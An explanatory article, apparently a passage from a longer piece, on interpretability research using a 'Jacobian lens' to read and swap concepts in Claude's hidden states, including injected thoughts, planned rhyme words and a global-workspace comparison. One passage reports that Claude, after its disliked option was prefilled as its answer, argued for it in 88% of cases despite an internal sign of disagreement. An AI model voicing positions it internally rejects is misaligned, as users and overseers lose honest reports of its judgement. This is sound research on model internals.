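An older method, the logit lens, applies the model's final scoring step directly to a hidden state from a middle layer, as if the remaining layers did nothing. The Jacobian lens replaces those layers with their average effect. A small change to the hidden state h at layer ℓ and token t changes the final-layer states at that token and at later ones. A matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, describes how. Averaging these matrices over tokens and 1,000 prompts gives one matrix for each layer:

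J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t.

The lens multiplies h by J_ℓ and then scores every vocabulary token in the usual way. Each token therefore has its own direction in the hidden state, called its lens vector. Moving the state in that direction tends to make the model more likely to output the token, now or later.

Averaging removes effects that depend on one context. Suppose moving along one direction raises the score of "lightning" by 0.4 in one prompt and 0.2 in another, while moving along a second direction raises it by 0.9 in the first prompt and lowers it by 0.9 in the second. The averages are 0.3 and 0, so only the first direction counts towards "lightning".

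The lens's highest-scoring words often differ from the next token. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude's next token is "8", but the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" scored highest partway through the word "crookedly". The lens showed the rest of that word, which was the next token, only in the last few layers.

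The lens may still be biased towards what the model will say soon. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) reports that the largest Jacobians connect nearby positions or involve a few particular tokens. An attribute that depends on text hundreds of tokens later could contribute little to the average, even if the hidden state encodes it.

### Swapping what the model reports

Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The lens showed "soccer" just before the answer. They measured how much of the hidden state lay along the lens vectors for "soccer" and "rugby" and swapped the two amounts, leaving the rest of the state the same. For example, amounts of 5 and 1 would become 1 and 5. Claude then said it had thought of rugby.

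Across 14 categories, these swaps brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials. This is a weaker criterion than the model naming the item. Some effect was also inevitable, because lens vectors are defined as the directions that make words more likely.

In a better test, Gurnee and colleagues used ordinary concept vectors, made in the same way as Lindsey's. They split each vector into a part they could build from 16 lens vectors, which they call its J-space component, and a remainder. The J-space component typically contained only 6% to 7% of the variance. But when they scaled both parts to the same size, swapping the J-space component put the new item among the top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder.

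Scaling the two components to equal length favors the J-space component, which is normally about a quarter as long as the remainder. But in a separate test with injected concepts, the remainder produced few reports even at several times the strength. When the researchers stopped the remainder from changing the J-space in later layers, its success rate in the swap test fell from 5% to zero. These results are good evidence that the reports depend on a small part of the hidden state.

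The researchers also adapted the injected-thought test by writing the start of Claude's reply, which claimed to have detected a thought, and letting Claude name the thought. Without an injection, Claude's most likely answer was "elephant". When they injected the lens vector for "lightning" into the user's message, Claude named lightning at the right point in its reply and not before. Claude named the injected concept in most trials, but this rate can't be compared with the 20% for Opus 4 and 4.1 because the reply already claimed detection.

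The contents of the J-space seem to reach the report through a small set of attention heads that copy them between tokens. Reports of injected concepts fell from 54% to 9% when the 1% of heads that did this most selectively were disabled, but did not fall when random heads from the same layers were disabled.

### Information that guides writing but not reports

A model can use a fact that doesn't pass through its J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude text with lines of roughly equal width and asked it to continue. Claude broke its lines at about the right place, but the lens showed no numbers. Swapping the lens vectors for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not move the line breaks.

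When they instead asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared in the lens and Claude answered "46". The same swap changed the answer to "65". Across 11 passages, the swap reliably changed the width Claude reported but not where it broke its lines.

The same could be true of response length. Dong and colleagues' probes may have read a signal outside the J-space, which would help explain why the models' stated estimates were so much worse. But line width is a property of text the model has already read, so predicting the length of a future response may work differently. To test this, a researcher could ask a model how long its answer will be, swap the numbers in the lens, and measure the estimate and the length of the response. If only the estimate changed, the two would depend on different information.

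### Planned words and possible judgements

The same method can change a planned word. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Claude continued "Prepared to face the coming fight." At the start of the second line, the lens already showed "fight". When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "fight" with "light" in the hidden states, the line ended in "morning light" instead. The word before the rhyme changed to suit it, so this counts as planning even by Hanna and Ameisen's stricter definition. The result also supports the earlier study of Claude's couplets, which used a different method.

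This is only one example. The larger test used 50 factual questions that require an unstated intermediate step, like the one about the spider. Swapping the intermediate concept for another produced the answer that fit the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. In the couplet experiment, Claude also wasn't asked what it was planning. Asking it to name the line's last word before writing the line, with and without the swap, would show whether its report and its writing depend on the same plan.

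The lens sometimes shows words that seem to describe the coming response more broadly. In one prompt, a user mentions having taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose. While Claude was still reading the message, the lens showed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". For 1,000 mg, it showed "safe". These words might reflect a plan to warn the user, or only an assessment of the dose. The base model gave similar answers but showed no such assessment at that point, so the response doesn't require the early signal.

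Other words resemble an unspoken objection. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to choose between two options and filled in the one it disliked as its answer. Right afterwards, the lens showed "BUT" much more strongly than when they filled in its preferred option or a factual error. Yet Claude went on to argue for the disliked option in 88% of cases, so an internal sign of disagreement doesn't guarantee that the model will express it.

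The closest result to a signal of correctness comes from telling Claude not to think about a concept while it copied a sentence. The forbidden concept nearly always appeared in the lens. Words beginning with "fail" also appeared in 93% of trials, compared with 17% in the base model, and never appeared when Claude was told to think about the concept. But Claude succeeded too rarely to compare successful trials with failed ones, so the "fail" words may reflect the instruction itself rather than recognition that Claude had failed.

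### Whether the J-space is a global workspace

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to a global workspace. According to global workspace theory in neuroscience, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialized processes at once. The J-space similarly holds a limited amount of information that the model can report and use for different tasks. Replacing "France" with "China" in the J-space changed Claude's answers about the capital, language and continent to those for China.

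They also list several differences. The brain's workspace depends on signals that loop back through the same regions, while a transformer passes information through its layers once per token. A transformer also has no clearly separate specialist processors competing to put information into a workspace.

The lens might also detect these directions for reasons unrelated to a workspace. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and Liu (2026) show that the lens favours directions along which small changes grow consistently as they pass through the network. They demonstrate this in a small transformer and in a statistical model that isn't a language model, and take no position on whether such directions form a workspace. Their theory explains some of the earlier results without requiring a workspace.

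The lens also returns a list of words without the relations between them, so "dog", "man" and "bite" could describe a dog biting a man or a man biting a dog. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) investigates this limitation in three open models, Qwen 3.6-27B and two versions of Gemma-3, using lens matrices that other researchers can obtain.

*Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) provides some independent support. It reports that, in an audio version of Qwen3-Omni, concepts relevant to the answer became readable before the first output token. Changing the sound changed the concepts, and activation patching showed that the model used them. But the study used the logit lens, so it supports the broader idea that the middle layers contain readable concepts more than the specific claims about the J-space.

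None of these experiments tests whether a model has experiences, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on this. When they removed the ten strongest lens directions at each token in some of the middle layers, Claude described its own processing in more mechanical and detached language. It also became more detached when describing other people's experiences, such as opening a letter from someone they hadn't heard from in years. The J-space therefore helps Claude write about experience in general, whether or not Claude has experiences of its own.
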